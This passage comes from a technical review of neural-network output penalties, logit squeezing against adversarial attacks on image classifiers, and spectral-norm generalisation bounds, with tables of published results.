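The MNIST rows fit the explanation well, but the CIFAR-10 rows fit it only if more updates don't always help. That is plausible because the CIFAR-10 baseline seems to have trained for long enough. It reached 52.6% with 1,000 labels, and the best weight-decay result that Bietti and colleagues report for 1,000 images is 51.3%. Extra updates help little once a network has converged, and a batch with only one or two labelled images gives a noisy gradient, which could explain the drops in accuracy.

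All of this is inference from the batching rule and the published accuracies, and a rerun with equal numbers of updates would test it directly. If it is right, the penalty looked good on MNIST mainly because the network used for comparison had hardly trained.

The slice-sampling results on CIFAR-10 are the best evidence in the 2016 paper for a real effect, since the penalty beat an apparently sound baseline by 4.8 points with 500 labels. However, the paper does not report how much these results vary between training subsets, and it does not include a sweep over $\lambda$ for this version. Slice sampling also changes the batches. Rannen Triki and Blaschko list ratios of 1:4 for the two larger training sets and 1:10 for the two smaller ones. These are apparently ratios of labelled to generated inputs, so these networks may have had five to eleven times as many updates as the baseline.

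### Later tests with batch normalisation

The later papers made fairer comparisons. In the October 2017 version, Rannen Triki and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on ten random subsets of 600 digits. They used cross-validation to choose the strength of both weight decay and the function-norm penalty. But they drew the penalty's inputs from a variational autoencoder trained on another 600 digits, which gave the penalised network indirect access to extra images.

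Without batch normalisation, the function-norm penalty gave good accuracy and stable training, while the error under weight decay varied unpredictably. With batch normalisation, the penalty had little left to improve. Rannen Triki and colleagues write that batch normalisation alone was enough for good performance on MNIST.

The June 2018 revision used a harder test, with ten subsets of only 100 digits each. The penalty helped LeNet, but the benefit again disappeared with batch normalisation. Training also diverged with some of the Gaussian samples that Rannen Triki and colleagues tried as inputs for the penalty. The revision's abstract still claims an improvement over batch normalisation, so any support for that must come from image segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel.

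The 2017 version has a test of this kind on brain scans from 18 patients, which is close to the medical use that first motivated the method. The task was to outline eight structures deep in the brain. Rannen Triki and colleagues used three different splits of the patients, each with 11 for training, one for validation and six for testing. Mean accuracy over the eight structures was 0.57 with batch normalisation and 0.60 when they added the function norm.

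Accuracy improved on six structures, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on another. Nearly 40% of the total gain came from the left caudate, where accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.54. The means varied by 0.02 and 0.01 across the three divisions, so the improvement may well be real, but the evidence is weak. The penalised network also had an extra setting to tune, $\lambda$, which Rannen Triki and colleagues chose from three values using the single validation patient in each division.

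Those values of $\lambda$ ran from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$, much smaller than the ones in the MNIST sweep, but the penalty may still have had an effect. A segmentation network returns scores for every pixel, and each slice of a scan had 256 × 128 pixels. If the penalty sums the squared scores over all 32,768 pixels while the loss averages over them, the three values correspond to between 0.0003 and 3.3 per pixel.

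For the revision, Rannen Triki and colleagues trained ENet, a compact segmentation network, on 500 images from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The baseline scored 47.15%, 13.6 points below the 60.77% achieved by training on all the data. The abstract of the 2019 workshop paper, *Function Norms for Neural Networks*, claims a benefit on a segmentation task but doesn't give its size, so we can't tell from it how much of such a gap the penalty closes.

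### Penalising outputs on the training data

In *Generalization in Deep Learning*, Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) independently proposed a similar penalty, DARC1, that needs no extra inputs. It averages the absolute value of each logit over the training batch and penalises the largest average. With full training sets, DARC1 lowered test error from 0.26% to 0.20% on MNIST and from 3.52% to 3.43% on CIFAR-10. Each test set has 10,000 images, so that is six fewer mistakes on MNIST and nine fewer on CIFAR-10.

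In the 2018 revision, Rannen Triki and colleagues report that their penalty generalised better than this one, and attribute the improvement to how they sample its inputs. But the two penalties also differ in formula. One uses squared logits on generated inputs, and the other uses absolute logits on training inputs and counts only the worst class. Applying the same formula to both sets of inputs would be a cleaner test.

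Kawaguchi and colleagues also prove a result that supports the original complaint about weight decay. In a linear model with enough parameters, the weights can be arbitrarily large while training and test error are both arbitrarily close to zero. The surplus weight acts only on combinations of features that are zero at all the training and test inputs, so it doesn't change the outputs there. It would increase a weight penalty without changing a function norm sampled at the same inputs.

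### Replacing batch normalisation on ImageNet

The most informative test comes from Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), who weren't promoting function norms. In *Deconstructing the Regularization of BatchNorm*, they asked why batch normalisation improves accuracy on new data. They removed it from standard image classifiers and tried to recover the lost accuracy with simple penalties. One penalty, which they call functional L2, is the mean squared length of the logits divided by the number of classes. Up to a constant, this is the squared function norm estimated on the training images. Another, embedding L2, applies the same formula to the features that enter the last layer.

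Their networks without batch normalisation used Fixup, an initialisation that keeps the outputs from exploding at the start of training. This makes the comparison fairer than if they had just deleted the normalising layers. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
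| No batch normalisation | 94.9 | 95.5 | 73.1 |
| No batch normalisation, functional L2 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 76.0 |
| No batch normalisation, embedding L2 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 76.0 |
| Batch normalisation | 96.1 | 96.9 | 75.7 |

Penalising the outputs recovered half of the benefit of batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, most of it on SVHN and all of it on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN figures are medians of ten runs, and the ImageNet figures are averages of two, with little variation between runs. Unlike in the MNIST sweep, the weight of the penalty mattered. On ImageNet, accuracy rose and the norms fell as Dauphin and Cubuk increased the weight.

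This experiment shows that an output penalty can improve accuracy even with more than a million labelled images. It also suggests why batch normalisation cancelled the effect on MNIST. After standardising each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, batch normalisation multiplies it by a learned factor $\gamma_i$ and adds a learned constant $\beta_i$. The mean square of the result is $\gamma_i^2+\beta_i^2$. Weight decay on $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ therefore already penalises the size of the features, so a second penalty on size has less effect.

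A further experiment supports this account. Dauphin and Cubuk gave the ResNet-50 only one batch-normalisation layer, just before the average pooling that precedes the classifier. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.9%, nearly 70% of the gain from normalising every layer. By contrast, a penalty that pushed all the intermediate layers towards mean 0 and variance 1 reached 74.7% on ImageNet and made almost no difference to accuracy on CIFAR-10.

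However, the function norm may not be what caused the gains. When Dauphin and Cubuk compared networks with outputs of about the same size, those trained with functional L2 did much worse than those with batch normalisation. Accuracy was similar when they compared networks with last-layer features of about the same size. Functional L2 worked well only when it was strong enough to shrink the features too.

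In this experiment, the size of the features tracked accuracy better than the size of the function did, which is awkward for the theory behind function norms. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change the size of the features without changing the function, so feature size is open to the same objection as weight decay.

The penalty also helped a network that already used batch normalisation and strong data augmentation. The accuracy of EfficientNet-B8, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers of its time, rose from 84.3% to 85.1% with functional L2 and to 85.2% with embedding L2. Dropout at the last layer, a standard method, did as well as functional L2, at 85.1%.

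Dauphin and Cubuk have an explanation for this match. Write the last layer's features as $e(x)$ and its weights as $W$, so that $f(x)=We(x)$. If training uses squared error, dropout on the features is equivalent to adding a multiple of

$$\sum_{k,i}W_{ki}^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[e_i(x)^2\big].$$

The squared function norm is $\mathbb{E}\|We(x)\|_2^2$, which contains the same terms plus products of different features. It equals the dropout penalty when those products average to zero. For example, suppose one output adds two features, each with a mean square of 1. The dropout penalty is always 2. The squared norm is also 2 if the product of the features averages to zero, but it is 4 if the features are identical and 0 if they always cancel.

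With cross-entropy, the link to functional L2 holds only while the network has low confidence, probably only at the start of training. So the theory doesn't fully explain the EfficientNet result, but it suggests that when the 2016 paper compared dropout with the function norm, it was partly comparing two similar penalties.

None of these experiments limited the networks' slopes. Dauphin and Cubuk measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. It rose from 82.8% to 84.1% with functional L2, while batch normalisation left it at 82.8%. These corruptions are not chosen to fool the network, so the gain doesn't show that the penalty protects against an attacker.

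### Other penalties on a network's outputs

Several later methods also regularise a network's outputs, but most don't penalise the function norm itself. *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space* (Benjamin et al., 2019) penalises the L2 distance between a network's outputs before and after an update. This limits how much the function changes in one step, but the outputs can still become large over many steps, so any benefit wouldn't be evidence that functions with small norms generalise better.

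Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, start from a probability distribution over functions and penalise outputs that it makes unlikely. They evaluate the penalty at a chosen set of inputs, much as the function norm uses samples from $Q$. If the distribution treats the outputs at different inputs as independent, with mean zero and equal variance, the penalty on the outputs reduces to the sampled function norm. A distribution that expects similar inputs to have similar outputs gives a very different penalty. Suppose that the outputs at two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, so that their covariance matrix is

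$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The penalty is then proportional to $f^\top K^{-1}f$, where $f$ contains the two outputs. This expression is about 1.05 for outputs of 1 and 1 but 20 for 1 and −1, although the sum of squared outputs is 2 in both cases. Correlation therefore adds a penalty on large changes between similar inputs, which the plain function norm lacks. A gain from this method wouldn't show that penalising size alone is enough.

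The most widely used relative is probably the z-loss in language-model training. Google's PaLM model (2022) used it to make training more stable. With logits $f_i$, it adds

$$10^{-4}\Big(\log\sum_i e^{f_i}\Big)^2$$

to the loss. This keeps the sum inside the logarithm close to 1, which mostly fixes the constant shared by all the logits. Two-class logits of 5 and −5 give the same probabilities as logits of 0 and −10. The z-loss strongly prefers the second pair, for which the logarithm is nearly zero, while the function norm prefers the first, because its squared length is 50 and not 100. The z-loss isn't even smallest for the zero function. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and all its logits are zero, the logarithm is 10.8. The success of the z-loss in stabilising large models is therefore not evidence that a small function norm improves accuracy on new data.

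## Does penalising outputs protect against adversarial examples?

None of the function-norm experiments described so far tested the trained networks against adversarial attacks. The closest evidence comes from a defence called logit squeezing, which penalises the norm of the logits during training, usually on images with added Gaussian noise. This is almost a function-norm penalty in which $Q$ produces noisy copies of the training images. In its first tests, logit squeezing appeared nearly as robust as adversarial training and required far less computation, but most of the apparent robustness disappeared under stronger attacks.

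### From logit pairing to logit squeezing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to give similar logits to an image and its attacked version by penalising the squared distance between the two logit vectors. As a control, they applied the same penalty to random pairs of unattacked images, usually from different classes. They were surprised to find that this "clean logit pairing" also gave high accuracy under attack.

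A short calculation connects it to the function norm. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $Q$, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2^2=2\Big(\|f\|_{2,Q}^2-\big\|\mathbb{E}f(x)\big\|_2^2\Big),$$

which is twice the squared function norm of the network after subtracting its mean output. Kannan and colleagues guessed that pairing worked by keeping the logits small, which would stop the network from becoming overconfident. They tested this by penalising the norm of the logits directly, and on MNIST this squeezing did slightly better than pairing.

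Rannen Triki and colleagues wanted the samples for their penalty to be independent of the weights, while squeezing uses the labelled training images. Squeezing also includes the noisy images in the classification loss, so the network learns to classify correctly throughout a neighbourhood of each image. Noise alone raised accuracy under PGD on MNIST from almost zero to about 25%, so some of a squeezed network's robustness may be unrelated to the size of its outputs.

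For MNIST, Kannan and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and ran PGD for 40 steps from one random start. The squeezed network had 99.0% accuracy on clean images and 86.4% under attack, compared with 93.2% under attack for adversarial training. On SVHN, clean logit pairing had 39.1% accuracy under attack and adversarial training had 44.4%. Adversarial training with a $k$-step attack takes roughly $k$ times as long as ordinary training, while these penalties add almost no time, so the time saved seemed worth a small loss of robustness. However, Kannan and colleagues warn that their paper proves nothing about true robustness and that better attacks might follow.

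### Larger steps and ten thousand starts

Within months, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested logit squeezing against better attacks in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained their own networks with logit squeezing and Gaussian noise because Kannan and colleagues had not released theirs. They first ran PGD with its usual settings, then searched for the most damaging step size and number of steps. Finally, they repeated the tuned attack from many random starting points and counted an image as robust only if the attack failed from every starting point.

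On MNIST, the usual attack takes 40 steps of 0.01, and the tuned attack takes 200 steps of about 0.2, with 10,000 starts. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the usual attack takes 10 steps with 1 start, and the tuned attack takes 400 steps with 100 starts. The Tiny ImageNet attack is designed to make the network choose a particular wrong class, drawn at random. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test images.

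| Dataset | Training | Clean | Usual PGD | Tuned PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | Squeezing | 98.8 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.9 | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 83.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Squeezing | 81.7 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 65.7 | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
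| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 53.0 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Squeezing | 49.4 | 12.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 41.2 | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |

The CIFAR-10 rows show that a weak attack can be badly misleading. The squeezed network looked much more robust than the adversarially trained one under the usual PGD, but it was less robust under the strongest attack. It was 16 points more accurate on clean images. All the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 are low because the attacker could change each pixel by 16/255, twice the usual amount. On Tiny ImageNet, the squeezed network ended up with only four more correct images out of 1,000 than the ordinary one.

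Clean logit pairing collapsed in the same way, from 62.4% to 4.1% on MNIST and from 2.8% to zero on CIFAR-10.

These networks were not exact copies of the originals. Under the same default attack on MNIST, the squeezed network of Mosbach and colleagues scored 70.6%, while Kannan and colleagues had reported 86.4% for theirs. The original may therefore have been somewhat more robust, but the 86.4% doesn't establish this because it came from a single start with small steps, the test that proved unreliable.

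### Why a single start misled

The squeezed networks are a case of gradient masking. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists forms of it in which the gradient is missing, random or close to zero. An accurate gradient can also lead the attack to a local maximum of the loss where the prediction is still correct.

The two-unit network illustrates this if we take its output minus 0.5 as the margin, which makes the network wrong below $x=0.25$ and above $x=2.5$. An attacker who may move the input 1.1 by up to 1 can reach any point between 0.1 and 2.1, and the points below 0.25 fool the network. But at 1.1 the loss rises to the right, so PGD moves right and stops at 2.1, where the margin is still 0.4. The attack succeeds only if it starts to the left of the margin's peak at $x=1$, as 45% of random starts do. A single random start therefore misses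 the adversarial example 55% of the time, while ten starts all miss it only 0.3% of the time.

In thousands of dimensions, the starting points that lead an attack to an adversarial example can be much rarer. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, an attack with a single start will almost always fail and make the image look robust, while one with 10,000 starts will almost certainly find the adversarial example.

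Mosbach and colleagues found evidence of this when they plotted the loss around individual images in two random directions. The plots showed many local maxima for the networks with clean logit pairing, and some for those with logit squeezing. They also ran PGD 10,000 times on individual MNIST images for a network with clean logit pairing. For some images, the attack raised the loss above 2.3 only from a good starting point. Above that loss, the correct class has a probability below 10%, so another of the ten classes must be more likely. When Mądry and colleagues ran a similar check on their own networks, the final losses clustered tightly, so a single start was a much better guide for those networks.

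Attacks that don't compute gradients are a common check for masking, but they can also fail to find adversarial examples. One such attack, SPSA, estimates the gradient from the loss at random nearby points. Run from a single starting point, it left the squeezed network with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST and 13.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.0% and 1.7% after repeated PGD. High accuracy under SPSA is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

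### Squeezing as a replacement for adversarial training

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, make the most ambitious case for output penalties, which is that they can replace adversarial training. They begin with a first-order estimate of the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that changes the prediction from the correct class $y$ to another class $k$:

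$$\varepsilon_L=\frac{f_y(x)-f_k(x)}{\|\nabla f_y(x)-\nabla f_k(x)\|_1}.$$

Like the certified radius, this measure is a margin divided by a slope, but it uses only the slope at the image itself, so it does not guarantee robustness. They measured both parts in adversarially trained networks and found that the margins had shrunk, but the slopes much more so. They asked whether a penalty that shrinks the logits would also reduce the slopes.

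Label smoothing, which was tested alongside squeezing, trains the network to give the correct class a probability below 1 and share the rest among the other classes, so an unlimited margin is no longer optimal. Without noise, both methods failed. A label-smoothed MNIST network classified 99.4% of clean digits correctly but none under PGD. Its slopes had fallen, but its margins had fallen just as much, as expected from the scaling argument. The squeezed network without noise also scored zero under PGD, but it reached only 64% on clean digits, so its training had partly failed.

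*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, also from 2019, gives a more favourable account. It attributes the method's robustness to the smaller difference between the logits' gradients. But its formula for the required perturbation has a constant 1 in the numerator where the margin should be, so it leaves out the loss of margin that cancelled the benefit on MNIST.

The results changed substantially when Shafahi and colleagues added noise. On MNIST, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was about 11% with noise alone and 79% with noise and squeezing. Adversarial training still did better, at 93%. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, a squeezed network scored 52.3% under a 20-step attack and 90.5% on clean images. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 45.8% and 87.3%.

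Their squeezing penalty is $\beta$ times the unsquared norm of all the logits in a batch. For a batch of $m$ images, this norm is $\sqrt m$ times the sampled function norm. Unlike a squared penalty, which hardly affects logits that are already small, it pulls equally hard on small and large logits. With ten classes and the loss summed over the batch, the best solution is to make every logit zero once $\beta$ exceeds about $0.95\sqrt m$. That may be why training with noise worked on MNIST with $\beta=5$ but collapsed to 13% accuracy with $\beta=10$, since any batch size from 28 to 111 puts the threshold between those values.

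Shafahi and colleagues knew about gradient masking and tested the CIFAR-10 network further. Nine random restarts lowered its accuracy from 52.3% to 49.9%, and 1,000 steps lowered it to 40.9%. They describe these drops as slight but acknowledge that the network is less robust than the adversarially trained one under such attacks. The 11-point drop is too large to call slight, and it removes the claimed advantage. They also used far fewer restarts than Mosbach and colleagues, who used 100 on the same dataset.

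On CIFAR-100, the squeezed network was still more accurate than the adversarially trained network after 200 attack steps, at 26.0% against 16.5%. However, the adversarially trained network is a weak baseline because it was trained on a two-step attack.

They also argue that squeezing protects against attackers who can't see the network's weights. In these tests, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a different network and hopes they transfer. Squeezed CIFAR-10 networks kept up to about 72% accuracy against transferred PGD attacks, compared with about 64% for adversarial training. This is an advantage against that attacker, but it doesn't show that the squeezed network has fewer adversarial examples of its own, because the attacker never searches that network for them.

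### Small outputs by construction

*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical reason for keeping logits small. A flexible network that minimises cross-entropy on fixed labels needs infinite logits, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. With a squeezing penalty of $\frac\lambda2\|f(x)\|_2^2$, every optimal logit lies between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$. Finite logits are necessary for a finite Lipschitz constant but don't guarantee a small one, as the fast sine wave showed.

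Small outputs alone do not make a network robust. In one of their experiments, they passed each logit through $\gamma\tanh$, which keeps it between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ at every possible input, a much stronger limit than a small average over $Q$. The CIFAR-10 networks were still vulnerable to PGD, even with changes of only 4/255 per pixel, when the values entering the tanh were large.

Kanai and colleagues therefore replaced tanh with the bounded logit function, a similar curve that reaches its maximum and minimum at finite inputs, so that training would not keep pushing the function's inputs to grow. In ordinary training, it reduced the average $\ell_\infty$ norm of a ResNet-18's convolutional layers from 19.6 to 11.2, and it did well against PGD.

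They then tested all the output penalties against stronger and more varied attacks, using networks trained without Gaussian noise. Square Attack makes random changes to the image and needs no gradients. AutoPGD adapts its step size, and its targeted version steers the image towards a chosen wrong class. Both versions used five restarts. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for changes of up to 8/255.

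| Network | Training | SPSA | Square Attack | AutoPGD | Targeted AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Squeezing | 23.5 | 20.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.6 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 46.1 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, squeezing | 56.8 | 55.4 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| Wide ResNet | Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide ResNet | Squeezing | 42.1 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
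| Wide ResNet | Adversarial | 60.6 | 59.7 | 53.1 | 51.6 |
| Wide ResNet | Adversarial, squeezing | 61.5 | 59.7 | 53.0 | 51.4 |

The paper argues from the Square Attack results that output penalties do more than hide gradients. But the wide network scored 30% against Square Attack, which is gradient-free, and 0% against AutoPGD, so Square Attack must have missed adversarial examples that exist. The penalty was tuned separately for each attack, so scores for different attacks may describe different networks. That tuning makes the zeros worse, since they are presumably the best results among the five strengths tried. Label smoothing and the bounded logit function also scored zero against targeted AutoPGD on both networks.

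Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that output penalties alone don't provide enough robustness against strong attacks, and recommend them against weaker attackers. This is reasonable as a claim about how much effort an attack requires, but it doesn't imply that small perturbations can't change the prediction.

Some robustness remained on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.15 per pixel. Under targeted AutoPGD, squeezing raised accuracy from 44.2% to 49.7% on a small convolutional network and from 27.7% to 39.8% on a larger one. Label smoothing raised it to 61.7% on the small network and 37.9% on the larger one. This is the best evidence that an output penalty can help without noise or adversarial training. However, each setting was trained only once and attacked with five restarts, whereas the attack that broke the squeezed MNIST network of Mosbach and colleagues used 10,000 restarts.

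### Output penalties on top of adversarial training

A penalty that fails alone could still improve adversarial training. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, show that adversarial logit pairing already contains squeezing. For an image $x$ and its attacked version $\tilde x$, the pairing penalty expands to

$$\|f(x)-f(\tilde x)\|_2^2=\|f(x)\|_2^2+\|f(\tilde x)\|_2^2-2f(x)\cdot f(\tilde x).$$

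The first two terms penalise the size of the logits, and the last rewards agreement between them. Adding squeezing to ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 recovered slightly more than half of the improvement that pairing gave under a ten-step attack.

The last term matters a great deal when there is no other adversarial training, because it makes the penalty limit how much an attack can change the output, rather than the output's size. Pairing is then close to the adversarial perturbation penalty of Bietti and colleagues, which acts on the slope. Mosbach and colleagues trained networks with the classification loss on clean images only and added a penalty that pairs clean images with attacked ones. Against their strongest attack, these networks kept 88.9% accuracy on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.0% and 1.7% for squeezing.

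The benefit did not extend to larger problems. On Tiny ImageNet, a comparable network had only 0.8% accuracy under attack. Kannan and colleagues had reported that pairing raised accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 3.9% to 27.9%, but their attacks took at most ten steps. Mosbach and colleagues recount that Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye reduced the ImageNet accuracy of a network trained with pairing to 0.6%.

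Summers and Dinneen's best defence combined adversarial training with label smoothing, averaged pairs of training images and a modified pairing penalty. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for changes of up to 0.03 per pixel.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing only | 86.9 | 34.4 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Adversarial | 75.8 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
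| Adversarial logit pairing | 74.0 | 48.5 | 48.3 | 46.1 |
| Their combination | 68.5 | 51.0 | 51.1 | 47.9 |

Label smoothing alone lost most of its robustness when the attack took more steps, much as squeezing did. The combination was still six points more accurate than adversarial training after 1,000 steps, but only 2.5 points more accurate under SPSA. Summers and Dinneen infer that pairing and their combination mask gradients to some extent, but that a real gain remains. The SPSA test used only 1,000 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and even the remaining gain is uncertain. The combination also lost more than seven points of accuracy on clean images.

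The later tests by Kanai and colleagues better isolate the effect of squeezing. Under targeted AutoPGD, adding squeezing to adversarial training changed accuracy by +1.3 and −0.2 points on the two CIFAR-10 networks, and by −1.2 and +0.2 points on the two MNIST networks. These single runs show no consistent benefit. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the TRADES version of adversarial training reached 49.9% and 53.8% accuracy, while the best output penalty combined with adversarial training reached 47.6% and 52.0%.

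## Do networks with smaller Lipschitz constants generalise better?

Slope penalties have sometimes improved accuracy on new data, but they can change more about a network than its slope. More direct evidence comes from theorists, who have proved bounds on the generalisation gap that contain the product of the layers' spectral norms, and from experimenters, who have trained thousands of networks to test whether those with smaller norms or slopes have smaller gaps.

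### A bound built from spectral norms

The best-known bound comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Take a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_K$, trained on $n$ examples. With high probability, and leaving out a small term that doesn't depend on the network,

$$\Pr[\text{error on a new input}]\le\hat{\mathcal R}_\gamma+\tilde O\left(\frac{B\,S}{\gamma\sqrt n}\right),\qquad S=\prod_{k=1}^K\|W_k\|_2\left(\sum_{k=1}^K\Big(\frac{a_k}{\|W_k\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

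- $\hat{\mathcal R}_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ shrinks the second term but counts more examples in this one.
- $B$ is the root-mean-square length of the training inputs.
- The product of spectral norms limits how much the network can amplify a difference between inputs.
- $a_k$ adds up the lengths of the incoming weight vectors of all the units in layer $k$. Its ratio to the spectral norm is 1 if a single unit has all the weight, and about half the width for a square layer of random weights. For residual networks, one can measure $a_k$ from the identity matrix instead of from zero.

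Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), explains why a bound that divides by the margin $\gamma$ must also multiply by the norms to be valid. Without the norms, scaling up the logits would lower the bound without changing any prediction. In the full formula, the product of the norms grows in proportion to the margins.

The proof replaces the infinite set of possible networks with a finite list of approximations, built layer by layer. Later layers can multiply an approximation error by at most the product of their spectral norms, so this product determines how long the list must be. Like Bietti and colleagues' RKHS bound, the result holds for all networks in the set simultaneously, so it applies to the trained network.

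Bartlett and colleagues also show that any bound from this kind of argument must depend on the product of the layers' spectral norms. For the set of all ReLU networks where this product is at most $r$, the ability to fit random labels grows at least in proportion to $r$.

### Putting numbers into the bound

The four-layer MNIST network that Scaman and Virmaux measured had a product of 174. Suppose it was trained on 60,000 digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, whose root-mean-square length is about 9.4. Take a generous margin of $\gamma=10$ and set every ratio $a_k/\|W_k\|_2$ to its smallest possible value, 1. The last factor of $S$ is then $4^{3/2}=8$, and

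$$\frac{BS}{\gamma\sqrt n}\approx\frac{9.4\times174\times8}{10\times245}\approx5.3.$$

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. With ratios of 50, as for random layers of width 100, the bound is about 270. For the ten-layer network, whose product was 4.5 million, it is about 550,000 even with the smallest possible ratios. Bringing that below 1 would take about $2\times10^{16}$ images. Including the omitted logarithms would make all these figures larger.

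Most of the excess comes from the loose product. Replacing the 4.5 million with 108, the steepest slope that Scaman and Virmaux found in the ten-layer network, would reduce the 550,000 to 13. That is still useless as a guarantee, and the theorem doesn't permit the substitution.

A limit on the Lipschitz constant without any limit on the weights guarantees even less about generalisation. Luo and colleagues state that the generalisation gap is at most of the order of the constant $K$. Their derivation ends with a bound of $\sqrt2K$ times the largest sum of absolute values in any input, which doesn't shrink as data are added. An MNIST digit's pixel values add up to about 100 on average, so the bound is above 140 even for $K=1$.

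A sharper analysis gives a bound on the generalisation gap that shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows, but for the set of all functions with Lipschitz constant $K$ on $d$ inputs, the rate is only about $Kn^{-1/d}$. Halving the bound would therefore take $2^d$ times as many examples, which is about $10^{236}$ times as many for images of 784 pixels. If the images varied in only ten dimensions, it would take 1,024 times as many.

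### True and random labels

A bound that is far too large could still rank networks correctly. To test their bound, Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without any regulariser, once with the true labels and once with random ones. They tracked the product of spectral norms, which they call the Lipschitz constant, and the difference between test and training error. Both were larger with random labels. The VC dimension is the same in both cases because it depends only on the architecture.

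The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, as expected with cross-entropy, which can keep falling as the logits grow. Dividing the product by the margin removed this growth. At the end of training, the raw margins looked similar for both kinds of labels, but the margins divided by $S$ were much smaller for random labels.

The normalised margins did not rank every task well. They were about as small for CIFAR-100 with true labels as for CIFAR-10 with random ones, although a network can learn something about new images only from the true labels. Weight decay had no visible effect on the margins.

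The comparison also changes the task. Random labels are harder to fit and impossible to generalise from, so they could raise both the norms and the generalisation gap without one causing the other.

### Two thousand networks on one task

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) chose three values for each of seven training settings and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, 2,187 in all. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached about 0.01, so that all the networks fitted the training images about equally well.

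For each complexity measure, they calculated Kendall's rank correlation with the generalisation gap. The correlation is 1 if the measure ranks every pair of networks correctly and −1 if it ranks every pair the wrong way round. A measure could score well overall just by tracking one influential setting, such as depth, so they also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results.

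| Setting varied | Product of spectral norms | Product divided by margin | Path norm | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | −0.46 | −0.31 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Dropout | −0.72 | −0.78 | −0.19 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | −0.72 | −0.70 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Depth | −0.91 | −0.91 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Optimiser | −0.20 | −0.17 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | −0.14 | −0.15 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Width | −0.22 | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
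| Average | −0.48 | −0.46 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

The product of spectral norms has a negative correlation in every row, whereas the theory predicts positive ones. Networks with larger products therefore tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. Depth has the strongest effect, but the average correlation without it is still −0.41. The full spectral complexity of Bartlett and colleagues does about as badly, with an average of −0.43. Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment five times and also ran it on SVHN, with consistent results.

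Dividing by the margin barely helps here, probably because training stopped at the same loss for every network. For two classes, a cross-entropy of 0.01 corresponds to a margin of about 4.6, so networks stopped at that loss have similar margins and the division has little to correct. Bartlett and colleagues compared different stages of training, and margins grow a great deal as training proceeds.

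The path norm tracked the generalisation gap much better than the product of spectral norms did. It multiplies the weights along each route from an input to an output, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root. The badly aligned two-layer network in the section on spectral norms has a true slope of 1, a path norm of 1.4 and a product of spectral norms of 100. The product therefore failed partly because it describes the function poorly, and its failure doesn't show that the true slope is unrelated to the gap.

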